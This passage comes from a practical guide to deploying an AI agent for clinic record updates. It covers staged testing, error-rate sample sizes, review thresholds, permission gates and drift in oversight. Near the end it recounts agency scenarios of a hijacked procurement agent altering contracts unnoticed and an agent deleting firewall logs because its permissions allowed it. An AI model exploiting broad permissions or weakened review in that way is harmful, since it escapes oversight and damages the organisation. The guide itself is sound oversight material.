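- The agent should beat the simpler method by a margin fixed beforehand.

The last criterion is the most useful, because it stops a team from deciding afterwards that whatever the agent achieved was enough. The clinic might require the assistant to halve the time its clerks spend on emailed updates over three months, with no increase in errors.

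Arora and colleagues also list reasons to reject an agent however many criteria it meets, including a fixed procedure that already works adequately, results that nobody can verify, and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes. Yet one of their two examples, a system that coordinates hospital discharges, passes despite its direct effect on patient safety. They justify it by forbidding the system to sign discharge orders or change medication orders, and by requiring a clinician's approval. So an organisation can sometimes make an unsuitable task acceptable by giving the agent only the preparatory work. The proposal draws on advice from two experienced practitioners, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better choices.

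### The six agencies' limit

Cyber security agencies have given similar advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, co-authored with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is non-binding guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry.

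The agencies' main limit is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may carry less risk than giving them to an agent.

The agencies justify the limit partly by the weaknesses of current testing. Evaluations of agent security can give different results after small changes of wording, and only partly reflect real use. Until testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They also recommend widening access in phases, and illustrate the danger of excessive permissions with the example of a procurement agent that an attacker takes over.

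The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which an organisation could do with tests like those above. They also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and, for high-stakes ones, agreement among several agents as well. These safeguards would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks, so the agencies presumably expect some to go further.

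"Non-sensitive" is harder for the clinic to satisfy. A strict reading might rule out any assistant that can open a patient record, even to change a phone number. A looser reading would permit the change if the assistant's login showed only contact details, although some patients need even those kept confidential. Whether the law treats the data as sensitive is a separate matter. The looser reading seems reasonable for most patients, but a clinic that adopts it should record the decision and the reason.

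### Two objections to starting small

One objection is that the limit protects a manual process that may itself be bad. People made the penicillamine errors, and they make many others. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found an error rate of 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data. At that rate, the clinic's expected loss from clerks' allergy errors would be about $8,700 a month. An assistant with an error rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about $3,000 if staff caught the same share of its errors. That reduction would be worth far more than the 30 hours of typing the assistant saved.

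This is a good argument, and it makes accuracy worth most in the tasks that the agencies would exclude. But it depends on the assistant being more accurate, and 300 entries a month provide little evidence about such a rare error. Double entry, in which two people type the data independently and a third resolves any differences, is one safer way to improve accuracy. Garza and colleagues found that it had an error rate of 0.14%. The studies behind the two rates used different data, so the comparison is rough. If the comparison held at the clinic, double entry would avoid about $4,500 of expected loss a month for about $750 of extra typing, plus the time spent resolving differences.

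More accurate typing would not fix every weakness in the records either, because an assistant can't copy information that nobody collected. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, a 2026 study of primary care and hospital systems, found that the severity of the allergic reaction was unknown in more than 90% of cases.

The clinic could still benefit from an assistant without letting it change allergy records. An ordinary database search would list every patient with a recorded penicillamine allergy. The assistant could then search each patient's old letters for the original reaction and show a clinician what it found. This would be low-risk because the assistant changes nothing, but the data would be highly sensitive. An organisation that follows the agencies' limit on both risk and data sensitivity could not use the assistant this way, and some patients might be worse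 off.

The other objection is that easy tasks reveal little about hard ones. Garza and colleagues found an error rate of 6.57% when people had to find and extract information from medical records, about 23 times the rate for single entry. Judging staff by their typing would badly underestimate their errors in the harder job. This evidence is about people, but an assistant's success at copying a number from a labelled box is likewise little evidence that it can find an allergy in a three-page letter.

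If people correct an assistant more often on simple tasks than on complex ones, its good results on the simple ones reflect those corrections as well as the ease of the work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Nearly half of the actions in its data came from software engineering, so the pattern in clinics may differ.

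Phone numbers are a better first task than allergies. Starting with them lets the clinic check whether the restricted login works, whether staff report errors and whether the contract covers unusual cases. But the clinic won't learn how often the assistant would get an allergy wrong. To find that out, it has to test the assistant on allergies, using copies of records that no doctor will prescribe from.

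## Testing the assistant before it acts unreviewed

The clinic can test the assistant first on a copy of the records system, then on past cases, then in a parallel run beside the clerks, and finally on live cases with a clerk's approval. This order makes sense because a failure on a copy does almost no harm, and each later setting exposes faults that the earlier ones miss.

### From a copy to live records

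Staff can use a copy filled with invented patients to run tests that would be too risky on real records. They can cut the network connection during a save, or supply a form that matches two patients, and then compare the database with the task contract. They should also run each case several times. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) warn in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent may pass a test once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. They also cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7–8% of tests cover areas such as security and resilience, so the clinic shouldn't assume that its supplier has already tested what happens when the connection is cut.

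A test copy usually lacks the systems connected to the original, such as the nightly export to billing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes the consequences in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, most of which kept passing while it failed silently. People looking at the output caught about 70% of these failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest-lasting failures arose at connections between components, which no test covered. This is only one system, but a clinic with separate records, billing and reminder software has many such connections.

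To test the assistant on past cases, staff take old forms and letters, restore a copy of each record to its state before the update, and have the assistant update the copy. Without the restoration, the record would already contain the answer. Staff also have to check every mismatch between the assistant's entry and the clerk's against the form, because the clerk may have made the mistake. The clinic handles only 300 allergy entries a month, but it could test a year's worth of past entries in a few days.

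A test on past cases can mislead if the work has changed since. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicted from medical images which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.90 on past data. On new patients, it fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of new patients. The clinic could have the same problem if its past cases are paper forms and most patients now send emails.

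A parallel run deals with this by giving the assistant today's cases while staff still do the actual work. Hospitals call it a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team testing chest X-ray software hid the results from radiologists so that the software could not affect anyone's care. Hiding the results also keeps the comparison fair, since a clerk who has seen the assistant's answer is no longer an independent check on it. Another clinic's parallel run is a poor substitute for a local one, because a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, as a researcher warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

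*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for a smaller company's first agent, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline". According to the paper, shadow mode should reveal problems such as missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless requests for help, and corrections that employees make without anybody knowing. At the clinic, for example, a clerk may have been fixing patients' mistyped postcodes for years. Under the task contract, the assistant must enter the address exactly as the form gives it, so the parallel run would show a difference every time the clerk fixed a postcode, and somebody would have to decide whether the clerk or the assistant was right.

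Parallel runs are harder to arrange for an assistant that acts than for a model that only predicts, because the assistant and a clerk can't both save the same update to the live record. The clinic could copy the database each morning, let the assistant work on the copy, and compare it with the live database at the end of the day. Where they differ, a third person should check the form without knowing which version is the assistant's. That person should also check some cases where they agree, since the assistant and the clerk can both misread a badly written 7. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy such tools, found that practice still varies, so the clinic has no settled method to borrow. It should therefore write down beforehand which cases count, how long the run lasts and who settles disagreements.

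The last test uses live records, and a clerk approves each change. It is the first test to involve the assistant's real permissions, other people's simultaneous edits and the live link to billing. The clinic should keep both the assistant's original proposal and the version the clerk saved, or the errors the clerk corrected won't be counted. Because clerks miss errors too, someone should also check a random sample of approved updates from scratch.

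### Counting clerks' errors the same way

To judge whether the assistant's error rate is acceptable, the clinic needs to know its clerks' error rate. Published figures are a poor substitute because researchers count errors differently. Garza and colleagues note that differences in counting alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

The gap can be much larger when the unit being counted changes. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on research sites where staff entered all data twice and corrected the differences. At one site, 44.17% of people had at least one error in their data, but only 1.54% of individual values were wrong. Each person had about 1,000 values, so even a low error rate per value left many people with at least one error.

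The same confusion could easily arise at the clinic. Suppose an address has five fields, and clerks get 0.29% of fields wrong, the rate that Garza and colleagues found for single entry. If the errors are independent, about 1.4% of addresses contain at least one (1 − 0.9971^5). An assistant that got 1% of addresses wrong would be better than the clerks, but comparing its 1% with their 0.29% would make it look more than three times as bad.

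The assistant and the people it is compared with also have to work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. It also proposes a broad sample of adults, because it aims to measure general ability. The clinic needs to compare the assistant with its own clerks on ordinary days. Clerks who know they are being measured will probably take extra care, so their past work is a better guide.

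The assistant and people must also be compared on the same kinds of cases, which is easy to get wrong when the assistant can pass difficult cases to a person. Suppose clerks get 0.5% of easy updates and 3% of hard ones wrong. If one update in five is hard, their overall error rate is 1%. An assistant that handles only the easy updates and gets 0.8% wrong looks better than the clerks, but they get only 0.5% of those updates wrong.

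### How many cases are enough

An assistant that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The clinic therefore picks an error rate it wants to rule out, and tests enough cases that an assistant with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score. For an error rate of 5%, 58 cases are just too few (0.95^58 = 0.051) and 59 are enough (0.95^59 = 0.048). If all 59 are correct, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

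| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Working days at 40 cases a day | Cases needed if the plan allows one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.5 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 | 4,742 |

The second column is approximately three divided by the error rate. Dividing three by the number of correct cases in a row also gives a rough upper limit on the plausible error rate. After 20 correct cases in a row, an error rate of nearly 14% is still plausible, so a good first morning is very weak evidence that the assistant is reliable.

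The error rate to rule out should depend on how much harm an error does. For phone numbers, the clinic might be satisfied with ruling out 1%, which takes 299 correct entries in a row. For allergies, it would at least want the assistant to make fewer errors than the clerks. Ruling out 0.29% takes 1,032 correct entries in a row, or almost three and a half months of the clinic's allergy work. Ruling out 0.1% takes ten months. Testing on past cases would be much faster, provided they still resemble current ones.

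A good assistant can fail these tests, since one with a true error rate of 0.1% would make at least one error in 299 cases about a quarter of the time. However, repeating or extending a failed test makes it more likely that a worse assistant will pass. If the clinic allows five separate attempts at the 299-case test, an assistant with a 1% error rate has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of them. If the clinic plans 299 cases, sees one error and extends the test to 473, the same assistant's chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The clinic should therefore choose the number of cases and the permitted errors before it starts. If it fixes a fault and tests again, it needs new cases, because the assistant's instructions may now fit the old ones too closely.

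### Rare and awkward cases

The arithmetic above concerns the average error rate, and an assistant can do well on average while failing badly on something rare. At the clinic, for example, one update in 200 involves a confidential address. Suppose the assistant should stop and ask about all of these but goes ahead with half, and makes errors in only 0.2% of the other updates. Its overall error rate is 0.45%, so it could well pass a test designed to rule out a rate of 1%.

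The clinic therefore needs a separate sample for each kind of case where an error could do serious harm. To be 95% confident that the assistant mishandles fewer than 5% of confidential addresses, the clinic needs to test 59 of them and find no errors. Waiting for 59 to turn up would take about 11,800 updates, which is the clinic's entire volume for 30 working days. Staff can assemble them much faster by searching past records for the confidentiality flag and creating more cases on the copy. They should vary the cases, because 59 versions of the same letter would test little more than one would. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly requires researchers to document tests on unusual images before a model moves beyond shadow mode.

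The difficult cases should stay out of the main error count. If the clinic adds 59 of them to 299 ordinary ones and divides all the errors by 358, it gets the error rate it would have if one patient in six had a confidential address.

The clinic also has to think of the awkward cases before it can test them. Huo and colleagues say that there is no accepted standard for how thoroughly a set of tests covers an agent's behaviour, and that practitioners rely on their own judgement. The cases where the task contract requires the assistant to stop are a good starting point.

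### What can undermine the numbers

The sample sizes assume that the cases are independent. But an assistant that misreads one employer's insurance form will probably misread every copy of it, so three hundred updates from a handful of forms may provide little more evidence than a handful of cases. Repeating a case doesn't add to the sample either. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, groups repeated runs of a case together and does not count them as new cases. It also requires the analysis to account for cases that share a patient, customer or site.

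The test cases must also represent the work the assistant will do. A parallel run in July would miss the students who move in September. Letting clerks choose which updates to give the assistant is worse, because they will naturally pick the tidy ones. Drawing at random from all incoming updates avoids this.

Finally, the system has to stay the same, because a new model from the supplier, an edited skill or a redesigned form can make the old results irrelevant. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish these from changes that affect only the calculation, such as a higher target, which the clinic can handle by recalculating from the saved results. It has to run the cases again if the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially.

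### Choosing which results to release

So far, the clinic has tested the assistant as a whole. But an assistant that makes too many errors overall may still be reliable on some cases, if the clinic can tell which ones. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for this. At the clinic, it might apply to patients' emails about a change of address, and would work as follows:

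1. A generator, which is an AI model, reads the email and proposes an address. A verifier, usually another model, gives the proposal a score from 0 to 1 and some feedback. If the score reaches a threshold, the system releases the result. Otherwise, the generator tries again, and if it runs out of attempts the email goes to a clerk.
2. The clinic lists the rules it might use. Each rule combines a threshold with a limit on attempts. Three thresholds and limits of one to ten attempts give 30 rules.
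3. In a pilot, the system randomly assigns each email to one threshold and works until a proposal passes or it has made ten attempts. If a proposal passes, an experienced clerk labels it right or wrong. Emails with no passing proposal need no label, but they count when the clinic works out how much of the work a rule would automate.
4. For each rule, a statistical test asks how likely so few errors would be if the rule's true error rate were at the clinic's tolerance.
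5. Among the rules that pass, the clinic picks the one with the highest automation rate, which is the share of emails that no clerk has to review. If none passes, clerks handle everything.

Some labels apply to several rules. If a proposal passes on the third attempt, every rule with the same threshold and a limit of three or more attempts would have released it. The label is not reliable evidence about rules with other thresholds, because they might have released a different attempt.

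The test in step 4 extends the earlier sample-size arithmetic to allow for errors. If a rule released R results in the pilot and all were right, the test value is (1 − tolerance)^R. Cho and Sun used a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence. With these settings, the clinic would need 45 correct results to approve a single rule. With 30 rules, a bad one might easily pass by luck, so the method makes each test stricter. A rule that allows all ten attempts is then certain to pass after 88 correct results. The chance of approving at least one of the 30 rules with a true error rate at or above the tolerance is at most 10%. This holds however poor the verifier's scores are, as long as the cases are independent and neither model changes.

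### Why a stricter threshold can release more errors

The labels are a lot of work, but they are needed even if the system releases only results with high scores. Raising the score threshold can increase the share of released results that are wrong, even though it never increases the share of work that the system releases.

A stricter confidence threshold can raise the error rate among released results if it holds back mostly correct ones. Suppose a system releases 100 addresses, of which four are wrong, and the verifier is very confident about all four. If a stricter threshold holds back 50 correct addresses, the four errors remain among the 50 still released, so the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%.

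A stricter threshold can also change which attempt the system releases. Cho and Sun prove this with a small example, shown here as three emails. The generator's second attempt is always wrong, and its first and third are always right.

| | Email A | Email B | Email C | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for attempts 1, 2 and 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | |
| Released at a threshold of 0.25 | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 (wrong) | Attempt 3 | 1 of 3 |
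| Released at a threshold of 0.50 | Attempt 2 (wrong) | Attempt 2 (wrong) | Attempt 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Released at a threshold of 0.75 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 3 | 0 of 3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 makes the system reject a correct first attempt at email A and release a wrong second attempt. All three thresholds release the same amount of work, so this error would not show up in the automation rate.

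The effect of allowing more attempts is just as unpredictable. On a set of difficult financial questions, Cho and Sun found that allowing a second attempt raised the error rate among released answers from 13.46% to 14.44% at a threshold of 0.90. At a threshold of 1.00, going from one attempt to ten lowered it from 6.25% to 1.48%, although the 6.25% figure rests on only two errors.

### What the labels bought

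Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports. A typical question asks for the growth in one division's service sales in the year when its product sales were highest. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, generated the answers, and a stronger model verified them. Revision raised accuracy on the 7,495 questions set aside for calibration from 53.60% on the first attempt to 88.65% on the tenth. More than 11% of the answers were still wrong, above the 5% tolerance.

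They then used between 1,000 and 5,000 labels to choose a rule, repeated this 30 times for each number of labels, and tested every chosen rule on the same 1,000 new questions.

| Method | Automation rate | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun, 1,000 labels | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun, 3,000 labels | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Cho and Sun, 5,000 labels | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Several scores in a row of at least 0.90 or 0.95 | 76.90–86.90% | 5.72–8.17% |
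| Several perfect scores in a row | 0.10–1.30% | 0% |

The last two rows show simple rules that use no labels and release an answer after three or five high scores in a row. They either exceeded the 5% tolerance or automated almost nothing.

The averages misleadingly suggest gradual progress. With 1,000 labels, the method approved nothing in 27 of the 30 repetitions. In the other three, it chose the rule of a perfect score with up to ten attempts, which automated 25% of the questions. With 5,000 labels, it chose that rule 29 times. An office that used the method once would therefore probably automate either nothing or about a quarter of the work, and more labels would make the quarter more likely.

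The method needed so many labels partly because most of them went to thresholds it didn't choose. Far more answers passed at 0.90 and 0.95 than at 1.00, so at most about one label in eight concerned the rule it eventually chose. A clinic with good reason to consider only one threshold could use fewer labels.

The number of labels needed also depends on the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance. In a simulation with a 10% tolerance, Cho and Sun needed 600 labels to reach their automation target reliably when the gap was five percentage points, and 16,300 when it was one. They also prove that no method can avoid needing more labels as the gap narrows by running the AI more often without labels, since those runs show how often answers pass but not whether they are right. On the difficult questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of 1.48%, yet with up to 800 labels the method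 never approved it at the 5% tolerance.

Labeling might still save the clinic time overall. If checking an address takes two minutes, 5,000 labels take about 167 hours. Automating a quarter of the clinic's 8,000 monthly updates would save 200 hours of typing every month. But this assumes that the clinic gets a similar result. A 5% tolerance is also too high for addresses if clerks get only 1.4% wrong, and a lower one would probably require more labels.

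The labels in the study were also cleaner than a clinic's would be. They came from an automatic grader rather than from accountants at work, and Cho and Sun corrected the grader against the original reports with help from an AI tool. Cho and Sun also dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not determine reliably, but a clinic can't drop the emails its experts disagree about.

### Finding the cheapest amount of review

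READY, the method from Chatrath and colleagues at the company Scale AI, starts from a different requirement. Cho and Sun limit the errors among results that nobody reviews. READY sets a target for all the work, including the cases that people review, and looks for the cheapest policy that meets it:

Overall reliability = share released × accuracy of released cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

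Chatrath and colleagues tested an agent on 750 audits of patient records. In one, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, gives one of four verdicts and states how confident it is. Verdicts with confidence above a single threshold go out without review, and a clinician reviews the rest.

They used half of the cases to find the threshold that met the target with the least review, then tested it unchanged on the other 375. The policy qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence estimate reached the 76% target. Because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases tends to do worse on the next, they aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing it. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

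| System | Accuracy without review | Share needing review | Overall reliability | Lower estimate | Qualified at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its verdicts were right. An office that compared only accuracy would miss this difference in staff time.

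GLM-5.2 shows why the lower estimate matters. It needed the least review of the 16 systems and just cleared the target on average, but it did not qualify because 375 cases were too few to show that it would clear the target again. The other 15 systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician, which would save no review.

The results depend on an unmeasured assumption that reviewers get 90% of their cases right. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if reviewers were right only 67.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. The clinic should measure how often its own staff are right, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure reviewer accuracy too.

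The overall figure can also be good when the figure for unreviewed work is poor. Calculated from the published numbers, about 16% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5's policy released without review were wrong. The policy qualified because the target was low and the assumed reviewers did better than the agent. It would clearly fail under Cho and Sun's 5% tolerance. If a doctor may act on a record that nobody has checked, the clinic needs a separate limit on errors in unchecked records, and can then use READY's approach to compare the cost of different ways to meet it.

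Both studies graded answers, and neither agent changed any records. At the clinic, an assistant could enter the right address but also overwrite a relative's. The person who labels the pilot cases should therefore mark an update as wrong if it breaks any part of the task contract, even if the address is correct.

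## Deciding when to widen, hold or withdraw its authority

Test results show how well the assistant works within the scope tested. If the results are good, staff will soon want it to do more. The clinic can control this with gates, which are decision points where the clinic must have specified evidence before widening the assistant's scope.

### A gate for one change

Suppose the assistant has prepared phone-number changes for several weeks, and a clerk has approved each one. The records manager now wants the assistant to save the changes itself while a clerk checks a sample. She is the process owner, the named person responsible for a procedure's results, regardless of who or what carries it out. Her proposal could fit on one page.

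| Part of the gate | Phone numbers at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Change proposed | Phone-number updates move from "act after approval" to "act with sampled review". Nothing else changes. |
| Evidence required | 299 randomly chosen proposals in a row are correct as the assistant first wrote them. On a test copy, it stops at all 59 confidential records. |
| Who decides | The records manager proposes the change. A nurse who relies on the phone numbers has to agree. |
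| Trial period | Eight weeks at 100 updates a day. A clerk checks 20 of them, chosen at random. |
| Triggers for withdrawal | Any change to the wrong patient's record; two or more errors in a week's 100 checks; a week in which nobody finished the checks; a new model or a redesigned form |
| What happens then | Clerks approve every update again from the same day. |
| Expiry | Six months after the decision, approval of every update returns unless both people renew the permission. |

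The proposal contains only one change so that the clinic knows what to reverse if errors rise. If the assistant also started updating the billing system that week, nobody could tell which change had caused the errors. The trial is small so that clerks could take the work back at short notice. At six minutes each, 100 updates would take them ten hours to type.

The nurse is included because the records manager gains from every hour saved. She should be able to open the test results herself, not just a summary. Guidance co-written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that the people who design or run a system should decide when it needs human approval, and that agents should never change their own permissions.

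The second trigger is a compromise between missing problems and raising false alarms. If the assistant gets 0.5% of updates wrong, a week's sample will contain two or more errors about 9% of the time, which means a false alarm roughly every eleven weeks. The trigger goes off in 60% of weeks at an error rate of 2%, and in 96% at 5%. These figures optimistically assume that the clerk notices every error in the updates she checks. A false alarm leads to some extra checking, so the clinic can tolerate a few.

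The trial should stop the first time the assistant changes the wrong patient's record. It should also stop if a week passes without anyone checking the assistant's work, because errors could have gone unnoticed. The agencies recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. That seems wise at the clinic too, because a manager with a backlog could easily find a reason to delay.

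If the wider scope has an expiry date, it lapses unless the clinic renews it. The agencies recommend expiry dates for authority that agents pass to one another, and the same idea works for authority that people give to an agent. Renewal can become a formality, so the manager should have to justify it with recent results rather than the results used for the original approval.

### Which evidence carries over

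Good results at one scope are partial evidence that an assistant will work well at a larger one. The strength of that evidence depends on which of the five ways the scope is growing. A new model or new software needs its own row because it can change the assistant's behaviour without changing its scope.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still applies | Evidence to gather again |
|---|---|---|
| More cases, from 40 addresses a day to 200 | The error rate, if the new cases resemble the old ones | Whether they do; whether clerks can keep up with approvals |
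| A new task type, such as phone numbers | The login's limits; how the assistant handles a failed save | A task contract, the error rate and the awkward cases for the new task |
| A new system, such as billing | How well the assistant reads forms | Errors when saving; what happens if one system accepts a change and the other rejects it |
| Wider permissions, such as merging records | Accuracy on the old task | Whether the assistant ever merges records when it shouldn't |
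| Less review | The error rate of the assistant's original proposals | How many errors reach the records, and how soon anyone finds them |
| A new model or redesigned software | The task contract, the test cases and the clerks' own error rate | All the assistant's results |

Giving the assistant more cases may be less safe than it looks, because the first 40 a day may have been the straightforward ones. More cases also mean more approvals. At two minutes each, 200 approvals would take a clerk nearly seven hours, most of her working day, and she may start to hurry.

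Past success helps least when deciding whether to widen an assistant's permissions. If a clinic's assistant has only changed addresses, for example, that work hasn't tested whether it would merge patient records wrongly. The clinic has to create test cases that might lead to a wrong merge, such as two patients with the same name and date of birth.

The error rate before clerks make corrections is the one to watch when reducing review. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of updates wrong and clerks catch two-thirds of the errors in the updates they review. If they review every update, 0.33% of the saved updates are wrong. Reviewing only one in five raises that to 0.87%, even though the assistant's accuracy hasn't changed. A manager who looked only at the records saved before the change would expect the rate to stay at 0.33%.

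The clinic should assess a new model from scratch, even if the supplier calls it an improvement. The new model may well be more accurate on average but handle confidential addresses worse. The clinic returns to approving every update, runs the new model on a copy, and goes through the gate again. This might take a few days with saved test cases, provided some of them were never used to adjust the instructions. The supplier could change the model overnight, so the purchase contract should require notice.

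### Authority that nobody decided to give

A gate controls only the changes that someone proposes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a hypothetical organisation that uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's low-risk tools and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent at work.

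The organisation in this scenario gave a minor tool broad access on the first day and never reviewed it, so the tool came to control payments without anyone deciding that it should. A clinic could get into a similar position less dramatically.

Shared logins can widen an assistant's authority without anyone deciding to. If the assistant works through a clerk's login, someone may give the same login to a second assistant that books appointments. Each can then do everything the other can, and nobody can tell from the logs which one made a change. If the clerk becomes a supervisor and gains permission to merge records, both assistants gain it too. The agencies recommend that every agent have its own identity, and that organisations regularly compare their register of approved agents with the agents actually running.

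Permissions also often stay in place after they are needed. The clinic might test merging for a month, drop the idea and leave the permission in place. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Removing any permission that the assistant hasn't used for a month would prevent many such problems.

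It is harder to notice when other teams start relying on the assistant's work. Suppose nurses stop confirming phone numbers at each visit because the records now seem up to date. In the earlier loss estimate, staff caught 90% of 60 monthly phone-number errors in time, and the expected loss was $570. If the nurses' checks accounted for much of that 90%, and the share caught in time falls to 50% without them, the expected loss rises to $1,650. The assistant hasn't changed, so no gate would have applied. The process owner should keep a list of the teams that use the output and ask them to tell her before they drop any of their own checks.

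Finally, staff may switch off approval. Anthropic measured how often this happens in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds, so a manager who tracked only typical runs would have missed the change.

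Experienced users may still have been paying attention. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, argues from the same figures that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 17% of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

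The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been more willing to skip approval from the start, which may partly explain the result. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A clerk who lets an assistant save phone numbers automatically has no comparable test. The clinic should lock the approval setting so that only the process owner can change it.

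### How careful people drift into danger

An assistant's scope can also widen too far even when people consider every step carefully. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers slipped into poor judgment gradually before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and did not break the rules for the sake of a launch.

O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's boosters, and on several flights hot gas got past the first ring. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan recalls that the first time this happened, NASA tested the problem and accepted it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the risk as acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of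 deviance. People accept a departure from what they expected, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes normal.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, finds the same pattern behind the loss of Columbia 17 years later, which she helped to investigate. That time the accepted problem was foam that broke off and struck the shuttle. She explains why the warnings alarmed no one. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less, so a repair seemed to have worked. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others came so often that they seemed routine. All of this could happen at the clinic. For example, the assistant updates the wrong twin's record, someone adds a line to its instructions, and after two weeks without another mistake, everybody believes the line fixed the problem.

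Before each launch, NASA held a formal, adversarial review that had four levels and was open to all. She found that the reviews never stopped the shuttle from flying with these faults, because the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information. Each time the engineers accepted the damage, the next assessment relied partly on that conclusion. The staff had followed every rule, which made them more confident that the shuttle was safe. The nurse at the clinic could be in the same position as NASA's reviewers if she saw only what the records manager chose to show her.

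The comparison with NASA has limits. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the sample-size arithmetic applied earlier to the assistant, 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so NASA had little choice but to rely on engineering judgment. The clinic handles thousands of phone numbers a month and can count the errors, so precedent should matter much less. For allergies, the clinic is closer to NASA's position, since the harm is rare and a long run of good months proves little. Vaughan also acknowledges that hindsight draws attention to whatever preceded a disaster. Accident inquiries don't cover organisations that tolerated similar faults without an accident.

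Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how work can drift towards danger even without the kind of warning that people explain away in Vaughan's account. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place in a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work stops being safe. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do things to stay away from the second. Both pressures push work towards the third. People also vary their methods from day to day, and they keep the variations that save time or money.

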